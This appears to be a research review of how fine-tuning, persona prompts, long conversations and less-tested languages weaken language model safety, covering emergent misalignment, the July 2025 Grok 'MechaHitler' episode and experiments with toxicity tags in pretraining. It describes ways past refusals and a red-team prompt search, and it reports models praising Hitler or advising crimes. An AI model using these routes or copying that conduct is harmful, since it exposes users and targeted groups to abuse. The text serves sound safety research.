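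### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune an assistant on their own documents or for a single task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects the safety behavior a model learned earlier, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

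Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Both models tested also became less safe, though to a lesser degree, after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

Fine-tuning of this kind reduces the sum of −log p(a | s, u) over the examples, where a is the desired answer, s the system prompt and u the user's message. If the examples include no refusals, the sum doesn't penalize losing the ability to refuse, and changes that help with the new answers may overwrite it. Qi's team calls this forgetting and offers a second explanation, that training a model to always be helpful conflicts with training it to decline some requests. Either or both explanations could be right.

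Benign fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect when they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 harmless examples of sorting news articles by topic, although their paper, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, describes benign fine-tuning as a general risk. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 7% to 8%, and on two other collections it fell slightly. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the HarmBench rate rose to 93%.

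The type of task may explain the difference from Qi's result. A model that learns to answer "sports" or "business" gets little practice in complying with open-ended requests, whereas Alpaca consists of examples of doing so. Wang's team also trained only a small set of added weights, while Qi's main experiments with Llama 2 changed all of the model's weights.

Wang's team also found that refusals depend on a small set of words. They listed the 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant", that the assistant version of Qwen favoured most relative to the base version when answering harmful questions. Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5 cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Raising or blocking 50 random tokens changed the rate by less than two percentage points. A refusal usually appears within the first five to ten tokens of a reply,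 so training that makes other openings more likely can quickly weaken refusals.

Most of this evidence concerns compliance and may not apply to toxic wording, because a civil tone, unlike a refusal, has no fixed opening phrase. The best evidence here on toxic wording is Mohammadi Sepahvand's test with civil examples, in which the damage was slight in one model and substantial in the other.

Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its refusals. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened with a language that has little online text, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. In another experiment, fine-tuning on a small amount of toxic text in one language made a model less safe in others. An operator who tests the model only in the language of the new data could miss the change.

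### Narrow training and hostile characters

Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent character. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended the finding to bad advice. The team generated 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one field at a time and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

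To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after the harmful training and changed the strength of each. The most influential was the "toxic persona" feature. The text that activates it most strongly is usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned copies.

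The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so making that character more active lowers the loss on bad advice. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated answers. This resembles the mixture formula, except that training, rather than a hostile prompt, makes hostile text more probable.

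The effect appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took about three quarters. The toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, before any problem showed up on the test prompts, so monitoring it could give developers an early warning. The change was also easy to reverse. After a copy had been trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1%, and good health advice worked nearly as well. So little training probably suppressed the character again without removing it.

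The team counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts, so none of these results measure toxicity as Perspective would.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. The harmful training made features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play more active, and features for refusal and empathetic language less active. Strengthening a single feature in a Gemma 3 model that had received no harmful training made 62% of its answers misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect.

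The team also looked for the origin of these characters. The developers have not disclosed their training data, so the team searched a million web documents from an open collection for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had turned it into questions and answers. So the form of the training text, or its machine-written style, seems to matter as well as its subject.

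This complicates the case for filtering out such characters. A villain can be eloquent and polite, so a toxicity classifier would miss many of these stories, and deleting them all would remove a lot of fiction. The experiment also did not test the effect of removing them, because it began after the models were pretrained.

### Assigned characters and long conversations

An operator or user can bring out a character without further training by asking for it. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues instructed the ChatGPT of the time to speak as various people, and toxicity rose up to sixfold depending on the person. Even speaking as an admired person, the boxer Muhammad Ali, made its replies considerably more toxic. OpenAI has replaced that model many times since, so the sixfold figure is now mainly of historical interest.

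The mechanism still seems to exist. OpenAI's researchers found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to prompts that assign a model a character to get around its restrictions. Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 3 that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. They also cite newer studies with mixed results. In one, a villain's name alone produced hostile conduct, while in another, safety training kept models from convincingly playing openly malevolent characters.

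Conversation history can have a similar effect without anyone naming a character, because a model tends to continue the tone of earlier messages, including its own. Dan and colleagues report that in automated tests in several languages, models were much more vulnerable in longer conversations, and that tests with a single English message seriously underestimated the problem. RealToxicityPrompts cannot detect this effect because its prompts are openings of only about a dozen tokens.

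Retrieved text is also part of the context. When an assistant summarises a forum thread, the context includes the thread's insults. The assistant should report them without adopting their tone, but reporting insults and being insulting use much of the same vocabulary, and only a few tokens in a long text mark where the thread ends and the assistant's own words begin.

### Less-tested languages and adversarial prompts

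Most preference data come from a handful of languages, and the restraint models learn from them carries over unevenly to other languages. Dan and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave unsafe replies more often in languages with less available text. Some of these tests used deliberate attacks, but others covered people who simply wrote in their own language and got less restrained replies. In tests with PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages, toxicity tended to rise as the amount of text available in a language fell and as models got larger.

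This is harder to measure because toxicity classifiers may miss insults in the languages where the model is most likely to produce them. RTP-LX, a newer test in 28 languages, therefore has native speakers label the harm. People also adapted its prompts to each language, since a literal translation often turns a local insult into nonsense.

People who want toxic output can assign the model a character, switch languages, build up hostility over several messages, or combine these methods. Some use software to search for effective wording. Wolf's theorem suggests that post-training is unlikely to stop every attempt, but post-training can make the necessary prompt longer or harder to find, which may stop most users.

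### Grok in July 2025

The best-known public case is Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that answers posts on the social network X when users mention it. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames. According to xAI, the model itself had not changed. But NPR reported that two days before the posts, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's public system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction after the posts appeared.

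xAI's own statement, published on July 12, gives a different cause. It says that an update on the night of July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have answered responsibly or declined. The old instructions were active for about 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X. The company apologised and said that it had removed the old code.

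If that account is right, the same weights produced acceptable replies one day and praise of Hitler the next, and only the model's input had changed. The instruction to match a post's tone would have been especially harmful because it told the model to copy the hostility of any hostile thread it replied to. It might have done no harm in a friendly thread, so a test with ordinary messages could easily have missed the problem.

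But xAI is the only source for this explanation, and it had an interest in blaming old code instead of the model. The two changes to the instructions came within about a day of each other, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. That would take a controlled test, with the same model answering the same threads under each set of instructions. The published examples are also a poor guide to how often Grok replied this way, because users who noticed the behaviour began to provoke it and nobody outside the company knows how many replies Grok wrote in those 16 hours.

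We can learn even less about pretraining from this case, because xAI has not published Grok's training data. Grok must have been able to write antisemitic text, but that ability could have come from abusive posts that a filter missed, from history books and news reports that quote Nazis, or from the thread itself. Without the data, we cannot tell whether stricter filtering or tags would have prevented the episode.

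Kini and colleagues found that some system cards, the safety reports developers release with new models, contain no toxicity evaluation, so the cards are of limited help in judging how common such lapses are. Attack success rates are also of limited help because they measure how often harmful requests succeed, and an assistant that copies the tone of a hostile thread can insult people without any harmful request.

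## How conditional tagging works

A language model has to infer from the preceding words whether hostile writing is likely to follow. Castillo and colleagues point out that whoever writes those words, such as a user or the participants in a hostile thread, controls this inference. With conditional tagging, the operator of the finished model provides the same information through a tag.

### The procedure

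The best-known version comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split each training document into segments, which were sentences in ordinary prose and lines in computer code. The classifier Detoxify then scored every sentence for toxicity. Sentences that scored at or below a threshold got a "good" tag, and all others got a "bad" tag. For an invented forum post, with invented scores, the result could be:

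| Segment | Toxicity score | Tag before the segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bus was late again. | 0.0004 | good |
| The driver is a brainless pig. | 0.98 | bad |
| I'll cycle tomorrow. | 0.0005 | good |

The team's threshold was only 0.00056, so many sentences tagged "bad" would count as harmless under the common threshold of 0.5. The team chose 0.00056 by training models with several thresholds and comparing their toxicity and capability.

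Each tag is a single new token in the model's vocabulary. The model trains on the whole document, including the tags. If c_i is the tag of segment i and x_i is its text, training reduces

−Σ_i [log P(c_i | everything before) + log P(x_i | everything before, c_i)].

The second term is ordinary pretraining with one extra token of context. The model still learns to predict "brainless pig", but after a "bad" tag. The first term trains the model to predict the tag, and so to estimate whether the next sentence will be toxic. Some later methods use that estimate as a warning.

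To generate text, the software puts a "good" tag at the start and samples tokens as usual, except that it sets the probability of both tags to zero at every step. Otherwise the model would write new tags between sentences, as in its training documents, and would produce toxic text after a "bad" tag.

Blocking the tags during generation creates a mismatch with training, where nearly every sentence had its own tag. In a generated passage of five sentences, only the first has a tag, and its effect has to carry over to the other four. For code, Korbak's team avoided this problem by letting the model write further "good" tags before new lines and deleting them afterwards.

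### The origin of the idea

The method goes back to Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, which introduced the model of that name. They trained it on 140 GB of text and put a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews", at the start of every training sequence. The model therefore learned the probability of a text x given its code c:

P(x | c) = Π_t P(x_t | x_<t, c)

The code affects every token, including the first. Given the prompt "A knife", the horror code produced a story with a scream and a spider, while the reviews code produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Many documents also began with their web address, and users could make up new addresses to suggest a topic or a date.

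CTRL's codes were based on the source of each text, so nobody had to judge the text itself. Toxicity tags are based on a classifier's output instead, which makes them more relevant but less reliable, since the classifier can be wrong.

### Design choices

Korbak's team found that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, probably partly because a long, mostly civil page can get a "good" tag even if it contains a threat, so the model learns that threats sometimes follow "good". Tagging each sentence avoids this, though it lengthens the training text by about 4% if sentences average 25 tokens.

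Other developers use longer segments. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored samples of 2,000 tokens, close to the longest text their models could process at once. They scored each sample directly because a score for a whole document can be wrong for its parts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses segments of intermediate length. It splits documents at blank lines and has a language model label each piece for attributes such as topic, style and sentiment.

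A label can also be a number. One of the two methods that Prabhumoye's team tested puts "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" before a sample. The numbers work as two tags rather than as measurements, because the first went only to samples that scored below 0.1 and the second only to samples that scored 0.5 or above. The team labelled about half of the low-scoring samples and 90% of the high-scoring ones. It left all the samples in between, about 61% of the total, unlabelled to keep doubtful cases out of both groups. A finer scale lets the user ask for the very cleanest text, but gives the model fewer examples of each level to learn from. *Introspective X Training* (2026), for example, uses five levels for quality, from "low" to "high".

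The second method from Prabhumoye's team uses a written instruction, such as a sentence announcing a non-toxic post. The words of an instruction also occur in ordinary text, so the model can use what it has learned about them there, whereas a new token has no meaning until training gives it one. The team chose at random among several wordings, which should make the model less dependent on any one of them. However, anyone who can type a prompt can also type the instruction for toxic text. An operator can easily remove a special token from users' messages, but not every paraphrase of an instruction. *Introspective X Training* also tests written critiques, which explain why a document got its rating.

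A source label needs no classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain of each page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. Their main aim was to make training more efficient, but putting the Wikipedia address before a prompt also made the output less toxic. Replacing each address with a random string improved efficiency just as much, so the gain came mainly from marking which documents belonged together. A readable address is still more convenient for controlling output, because a user can guess its effect or invent a new one. Some large models now use source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a line with the type, language, domain and source of each text.

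A source label is an indirect guide to toxicity because it describes what a source's text is like on average. Wikipedia quotes insults, and people on abusive forums also discuss the weather. A toxicity tag instead describes the segment that follows it.

Developers also have to decide how much text to leave unlabelled. When Gao's team trained a model only on labelled text, it averaged 50.3 on ten ability tests when used without a label, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. They therefore removed the labels for the last 10% of training. Korbak's team left a random 1% of sentences untagged. Prabhumoye's team left 79% of samples unlabelled when using numerical labels and 65% when using instructions. Because more samples had instructions than numerical labels, it is harder to tell whether any gap between the two methods comes from the instructions themselves or from their greater number.

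Training can either teach the model to predict the label or leave that prediction out of the loss. Gao's team left it out because including it made the model slightly less capable. Korbak's team included it, and the developers of Step 3.5 Flash included it at first but later left it out. A model that has never learned to predict toxicity tags can still follow them, but it can't provide the warning described above.

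### What an ideal tagged model would write

Suppose a model has learned the tagged data perfectly. For a context c and a possible next segment y, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | c, good) = P(y | c) × P(good | y) / P(good | c).

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets tagging this way, using the version of the formula without a context. The first factor is the probability that an ordinary model would assign to the segment. The second is the chance that the classifier would rate the segment good. This chance does not depend on the context because the classifier scores each segment separately. The denominator is the same for every segment and makes the probabilities add to 1.

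A classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same text the same tag, so P(good | y) is either 1 or 0. The ideal model never writes a segment that the classifier would flag, and it scales up the probabilities of all other segments by the same factor. The result is the same as drawing segments from an ordinary model until one passes the classifier. Welbl and colleagues' check on the output was a limited version of this, with at most four retries. A tagged model doesn't need a classifier while generating text.

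Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic segments and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a neutral context where 2% of continuations are toxic, 10,000 continuations include 200 toxic and 9,800 clean ones. The classifier tags 20 of the toxic ones and 9,702 of the clean ones "good", so the toxic share after that tag is 20/9,722, or about 0.2%.

In a hostile context where half of the continuations are toxic, 500 toxic and 4,950 clean continuations pass, so the toxic share is 500/5,450, or about 9%. This is over 40 times the earlier share, with the same classifier and tag.

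If the classifier catches a share r of toxic segments and flags a share f of clean ones, the tag multiplies the odds of toxic text by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which here is 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth. The table also shows a better classifier, which catches 99% of toxic segments and still flags 1% of clean ones.

| Toxic share without a tag | After "good", 90% caught | After "good", 99% caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
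| 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 48% | 8% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% |

The tag cuts the share of toxic text by about 90% when that share is already low, but has much less effect when the context makes toxic text almost certain. It reweights the continuations that the context suggests but cannot replace them with others. Across 25 single-segment completions in the neutral context, the chance of at least one being toxic would be about 5% with the tag and 40% without it. In the hostile context, it would be about 91% even with the tag.

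### Errors that the model inherits

The same formula applies to text that the classifier misjudges, such as a sarcastic insult that it never flags. In the neutral context, 97.2% of continuations pass, so the tag makes this insult 1/0.972 times as likely, an increase of 3%. In the hostile context, only 54.5% pass, so the tag makes the insult 83% more likely. A tagged model in a hostile thread would thus write fewer open insults and more veiled ones.

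A test with the same classifier and threshold would not reveal this. Every segment from the ideal model passes the classifier by definition, so measured toxicity would be zero in both contexts, even though 9% of the segments in the hostile context are toxic.

Conditional tagging makes wrongly flagged text rarer in the neutral context. If the classifier flags 30% of harmless sentences about gay people, the ideal model will write such sentences about 28% less often there. The model still learns from the flagged sentences, but mostly as text that follows a "bad" tag.

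Because toxic text is rare, many of the segments that get that tag are clean (98 of every 278 in the neutral example). Real classifiers can be much worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had placed in its most severe category. Only 2.7% were severe and 61% were harmless, including source code and safety data sheets. Such false alarms affect the toxicity of text written after "good" less than missed insults do. They mainly affect which harmless subjects and styles the model avoids.

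### Why a real model can do worse

A real model only approximates these probabilities, and its approximation is likely to be worst after hostile text, where the tag matters most, because civil sentences rarely follow a series of insults in the training data. Suppose that 1 segment in 1,000 follows strongly hostile text, and that half of those segments get a "good" tag. Then only 1 segment in 2,000 is an example of staying civil in a hostile context. Nearly all the other segments tagged "good" come from documents that would have remained civil anyway.

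In such documents the tag provides little information. Castillo and colleagues show that a label can lower the training loss only by as much as it reveals about the next segment beyond what the context already reveals. With a fixed classifier, this amount in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a "good" tag in that context. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In the neutral context p is 0.972 and the tag is worth 0.18 bits per segment. In the hostile context p is 0.545 and it is worth 0.99 bits.

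By comparison, a 25-token sentence takes about 83 bits to predict at a loss of 2.30 per token, the loss of Welbl's unfiltered model on the least toxic test documents. Ignoring the tag in neutral contexts would therefore raise a model's loss by only about 0.2%. Training rewards using the tag so weakly that a model may learn only a rough association between "good" and a polite tone, which several hostile sentences could outweigh.

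Castillo's team tries to strengthen the reward by splicing segments of training text so that the preceding words become a poorer guide to what follows. The model then has more to gain from the labels. (Their labels also cover hundreds of features instead of two, and reach the model through a separate channel.)

The position of the tag can cause further trouble. In their tests with hostile prompts, Korbak's team put the "good" tag before the prompt, which the classifier might well flag. If the prompt is the first half of a sentence and is so rude that no ending would get the sentence a "good" tag, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other cases. If the prompt is a complete sentence, the tag applies to the prompt, and the reply has no tag of its own, though it would almost always have had one in training. Putting another "good"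 tag directly before the reply would match the training data better.

A similar conflict may explain the early result with CTRL, whose Wikipedia marker lost most of its advantage when a web prompt followed it. In training, forum-style text rarely followed that marker, so the model had little basis for continuing such text in the style of an encyclopedia.

### Comparison with filtering

If a developer used the same classifier to delete the flagged segments, the remaining segments in a given context would follow the distribution P(y | c, good). An ideal model trained on them would write the same text as an ideal tagged model given the "good" tag, and 0.2% of its segments would be toxic in the neutral example. In principle, tagging has no advantage over filtering when the context is civil and the filter works on the same segments.

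In a hostile context, the comparison between the filtered and tagged models depends on how the developer filters. If the developer keeps flagged segments in the documents as context but doesn't train the model to predict them, as in the masking method for single tokens, the two ideal models make the same predictions here too. If the developer deletes the segments, the filtered model almost never trains on a civil reply to an insult and has to generalize from civil conversations, while the tagged model has at least some examples.

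Filters that remove whole documents differ more from tagging. For comparison, Korbak's team discarded documents with a high average toxicity score and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. The model still learns to write the insults in the remaining documents. In the earlier calculation with the mixture formula, such a filter made almost no difference after three hostile phrases. The next word was the insult 10% of the time with or without it. An ideal "good" tag would reduce that to about 1.1% if the classifier caught 90% of the segments with that insult.

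Tagging also allows a strict threshold without discarding clean text. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of toxic segments but flags 30% of clean ones. The toxic share after "good" would fall to 0.03% in the neutral context and 1.4% in the hostile one. A filter with this setting would delete that 30% of clean text, which is roughly why Dolma's developers rejected their strictest threshold. A tagged model would still train on it. After "good", the model would produce only the kinds of text that pass, but it could use the facts and language it learned from the rest.

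The tagged model has also learned what toxic text looks like, which should help it recognise insults. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakened this ability. The same knowledge lets the model write toxic text whenever someone supplies the "bad" tag. With no tag, an ideal model would return to the ordinary 2% in the neutral context, and Prabhumoye's team found that most of the improvement depended on supplying the non-toxic label. A filtered model is less toxic without the operator having to supply a tag.

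## How much tags reduced toxic output in experiments

An ideal tagged model, given the "good" tag, would never write a segment that its classifier flags. Trained models have fallen short of this by very different amounts. The non-toxic tag made no measurable difference in one experiment and cut the average toxicity score by 92% in another.

### Tags added to GPT-2

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues further trained the small version of GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, each with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" tag added at the start. In testing, they put the non-toxic tag before every prompt. They also further trained other copies of GPT-2 without tags, either on only non-toxic documents or on only toxic ones.

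The team also tried three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Vocabulary shifting raises the scores of tokens associated with non-toxic text. A word filter blocks swear words and slurs that appear on a list. PPLM ("plug and play language model") uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity: no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
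| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Tags | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Word filter | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 27% | 43% | 81% |
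| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 5% | 17% | 49% |

Tags reduced toxic output about as much as the word filter did, and far less than further training on non-toxic text. Assuming all non-toxic prompts carry the same risk, the share of toxic completions fell from 2.6% to 2.3% with tags and to 1.0% with non-toxic training. Tags helped most when there was no prompt, reducing the estimated share of toxic output by about a quarter, compared with little more than a tenth for either toxic or non-toxic prompts.

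Training on toxic documents raised the toxicity probability on harmless prompts to 77%, so a run of this length can change how GPT-2 writes. The tagged copy evidently learned only a weak link between the tag and the tone of the text.

PPLM has the lowest figures in the table, but the team generated only 10 completions per prompt because each one took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. If the 17% is the chance of at least one toxic completion in 10, the chance in 25 would be about 37%, well above the 23% from non-toxic training.

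### Tags in hostile conversations

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested tags on Reddit threads that already contained an offensive remark. The experiments used DialoGPT, a chatbot with 345 million parameters and GPT-2's architecture. Its developers had trained it on 147 million Reddit threads after removing threads with offensive phrases.

Baheti's team trained DialoGPT further on about 250,000 threads, each with a "safe" or "offensive" tag before its last reply. In other versions, the tag marked whether the reply agreed with the previous comment or was neutral. Agreement matters because a reply like "I know, right?" is harmless by itself but offensive as an answer to a slur, so the team trained its own classifiers on whole threads.

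The test used 500 threads that ended in an offensive remark. Two annotators also judged some models' replies to 250 of these threads, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Offensive, by classifier | Agrees with the remark, by classifier | Offensive, by people | Agrees with the remark, by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| "Safe" tag | 29.6% | 22.4% | – | – |
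| "Neutral" tag | 17.4% | 15.0% | – | – |
| Both tags | 20.6% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Further training on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% | – | – |
| Further training on safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% |

With the "safe" tag alone, the model was exactly as offensive as before, and the share of its replies with a listed swear word or similar term rose from 5.6% to 9.4%. The training data probably explain this, since about 100,000 of the 250,000 tagged replies were offensive, while DialoGPT's original data had been filtered. Further training therefore exposed the model to more offensive language, and the tag may have only offset that effect.

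The "neutral" tag seems to have worked much better. But its examples came only from threads in which every comment was safe, so the improvement may be due to the cleaner data rather than the tag.

Human raters found 57 offensive replies in 250 threads from the model with both tags and 65 from the untreated model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found 46 from the model trained only on safe and neutral replies. So selecting civil text worked better than adding tags after pretraining, both on web prompts and in conversation.

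### Scores and instructions during pretraining

Prabhumoye and colleagues, at Nvidia, labelled the data before pretraining. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 96 million or 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each, and later added models with 8.3 billion parameters. Some models learned from numerical labels and others from written instructions. For comparison, the team also trained models on filtered data, in which non-toxic samples replaced the 4.1% that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more.

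In the tests, each model completed every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts 25 times. The table gives the toxicity probability for models trained on 150 million samples.

| Parameters | Untreated | Filtered | Numerical label supplied | Trained on instructions, none supplied | Non-toxic instruction supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 16% | 34% | 14% |
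| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | – | 30% | 11% |

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic completion in 25. Averaged over the four smaller models, instructions lowered it by 61%, numerical labels by 54% and filtering by 17%. These reductions are relative, so 61% means a drop from about 36% of prompts to 14%. In the largest model the reduction was 69.5%, but one prompt in nine still led to at least one toxic completion.

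Without the instruction, the smaller models trained this way were only about 8% less likely than untreated models to produce toxic text, so they did worse than the filtered models.

Instructions had an advantage over numerical labels because the team attached instructions to 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and numerical labels to only 50%. When the team attached numerical labels to 90% of those samples for one of the smallest models, they lowered the toxicity probability by 59.9%, compared with 59.3% for instructions. The wording of the label mattered much less than the number of labelled examples. With instructions on 11%, 50% and 90% of the low-scoring samples, the average reduction was 44%, 56% and 61%.

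More precise labels did not help. When each label gave the sample's own score to two decimal places, such as 0.07, the toxicity probability fell by only 7%. Each value then had far fewer examples, and the model would have had to learn that 0.06 and 0.07 mean nearly the same thing.

The comparison with filtering overstates how well tagging did, because the two methods used different thresholds. The filter removed samples that scored 0.5 or more, while the non-toxic label went only to samples below 0.1. Stricter filters, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.35, lowered the toxicity probability by 31% and 37% in the smallest model.

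A filter as strict as the non-toxic label would have kept only about 35% of the samples. Welbl's team did filter whole documents at a threshold of 0.1, which cut the toxicity probability by more than half on non-toxic prompts and by about a third on toxic ones. Labelling may therefore be no better at suppressing toxic text than an equally strict filter. Its advantage is that the model can still learn from the other 65% of the data.

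General ability hardly changed with either method, as scores on five language tests moved by about 1% or less on average. Both the labelled and the filtered models got slightly better at recognising offensive text. The filtered models' improvement seems to contradict Longpre's finding that filtering weakens this ability, but this filter replaced only 4% of the data. When Prabhumoye's team removed toxic documents without replacing them, recognition got 8% worse.

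### A tag on every sentence

Korbak and colleagues got the largest reduction in toxic output and used the smallest models. Each model had 124 million parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2 small. They trained the models from scratch on 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens) from the Pile, with a tag before nearly every sentence.

The team had each model write 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt and measured toxicity by averaging their Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 for the model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model trained with tags when it was given the "good" tag, a reduction of 92%.

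If almost every passage scores close to 0 or 1, the average score roughly equals the share of toxic passages, so about 1.4% of the ordinary model's passages and 0.1% of the tagged model's would be toxic. The chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 would then be about 30% for the ordinary model and 3% for the tagged one. In Gehman's test without a prompt, GPT-2 started from a similar 33%, and tags lowered it only to 26%. The two experiments used different classifiers and passage lengths, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the tags' effect.

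Korbak's team compared tagging with four other ways to use the same toxicity scores in pretraining. They then trained each model further on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, to see what it had learned about language in general.

| Training method | Treatment of toxic text | Average GLUE score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pretraining | Imitates it like any other text | 72.1 |
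| Tags | Learns it after a "bad" tag | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Discards documents with high average scores | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of every token in toxic sentences | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives less weight to sentences that score worse than expected | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives less weight to toxic sentences | 58.2 |

Tagging produced the lowest toxicity scores, and filtering the second lowest. The two methods' GLUE scores differed no more than scores from repeated runs of the same test. A network with random starting weights scored 53.4 after the same further training, so reward-weighted regression had eliminated most of the benefit that pretraining normally gives.

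As a second measure of ability, the team took 4,096 texts x written by GPT-3 and computed the average of

log P_GPT-3(x) − log P(x),

where P is the probability that the tested model gives the text. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Of the five treated models, the tagged one stayed closest to GPT-3.

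Reward-weighted regression barely reduced toxicity, partly because the model still learns from toxic sentences, though more slowly than from clean ones. The method multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by e^(−s), where s is the sentence's toxicity score from 0 to 1. A sentence that scores 0 has a weight of 1, and a sentence that scores 1 still has a weight of 0.37.

Unlikelihood training has the opposite problem. It rewards the model for making tokens in flagged sentences improbable, by adding log(1 − P) to the training objective for each such token, where P is the token's probability. At the threshold the team chose, a toxicity score of only 0.00078 was enough to flag a sentence. Training therefore made many harmless sentences less likely, which probably explains the loss of ability.

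### Searching for prompts that defeat the tag

Generating text without a prompt is an easy test, so Korbak's team also searched for prompts that would bring out toxic replies. They began with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to write more. For each prompt, they computed the average toxicity of 512 replies from the tested model.

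In each round, they drew four prompts with probability proportional to e^(u(a)/0.1), where u(a) is the score of the replies to prompt a, and gave them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 new ones. A prompt whose replies scored 0.5 higher than another's was about 150 times as likely to be drawn. They repeated this ten-round search ten times for each model.

After ten rounds, the tagged model's replies still had average toxicity scores up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model, a string of direct insults, led to replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the tagged model.

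But that is still about 145 times the tagged model's score without a prompt. Scores also kept rising from round to round and showed no sign of levelling off by the tenth. Unlikelihood training resisted this attack much better than tagging did, with replies to the most effective prompt averaging 0.008. A developer who cared only about toxicity might prefer unlikelihood training, but it produces a less capable model.

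### Early and late tagging

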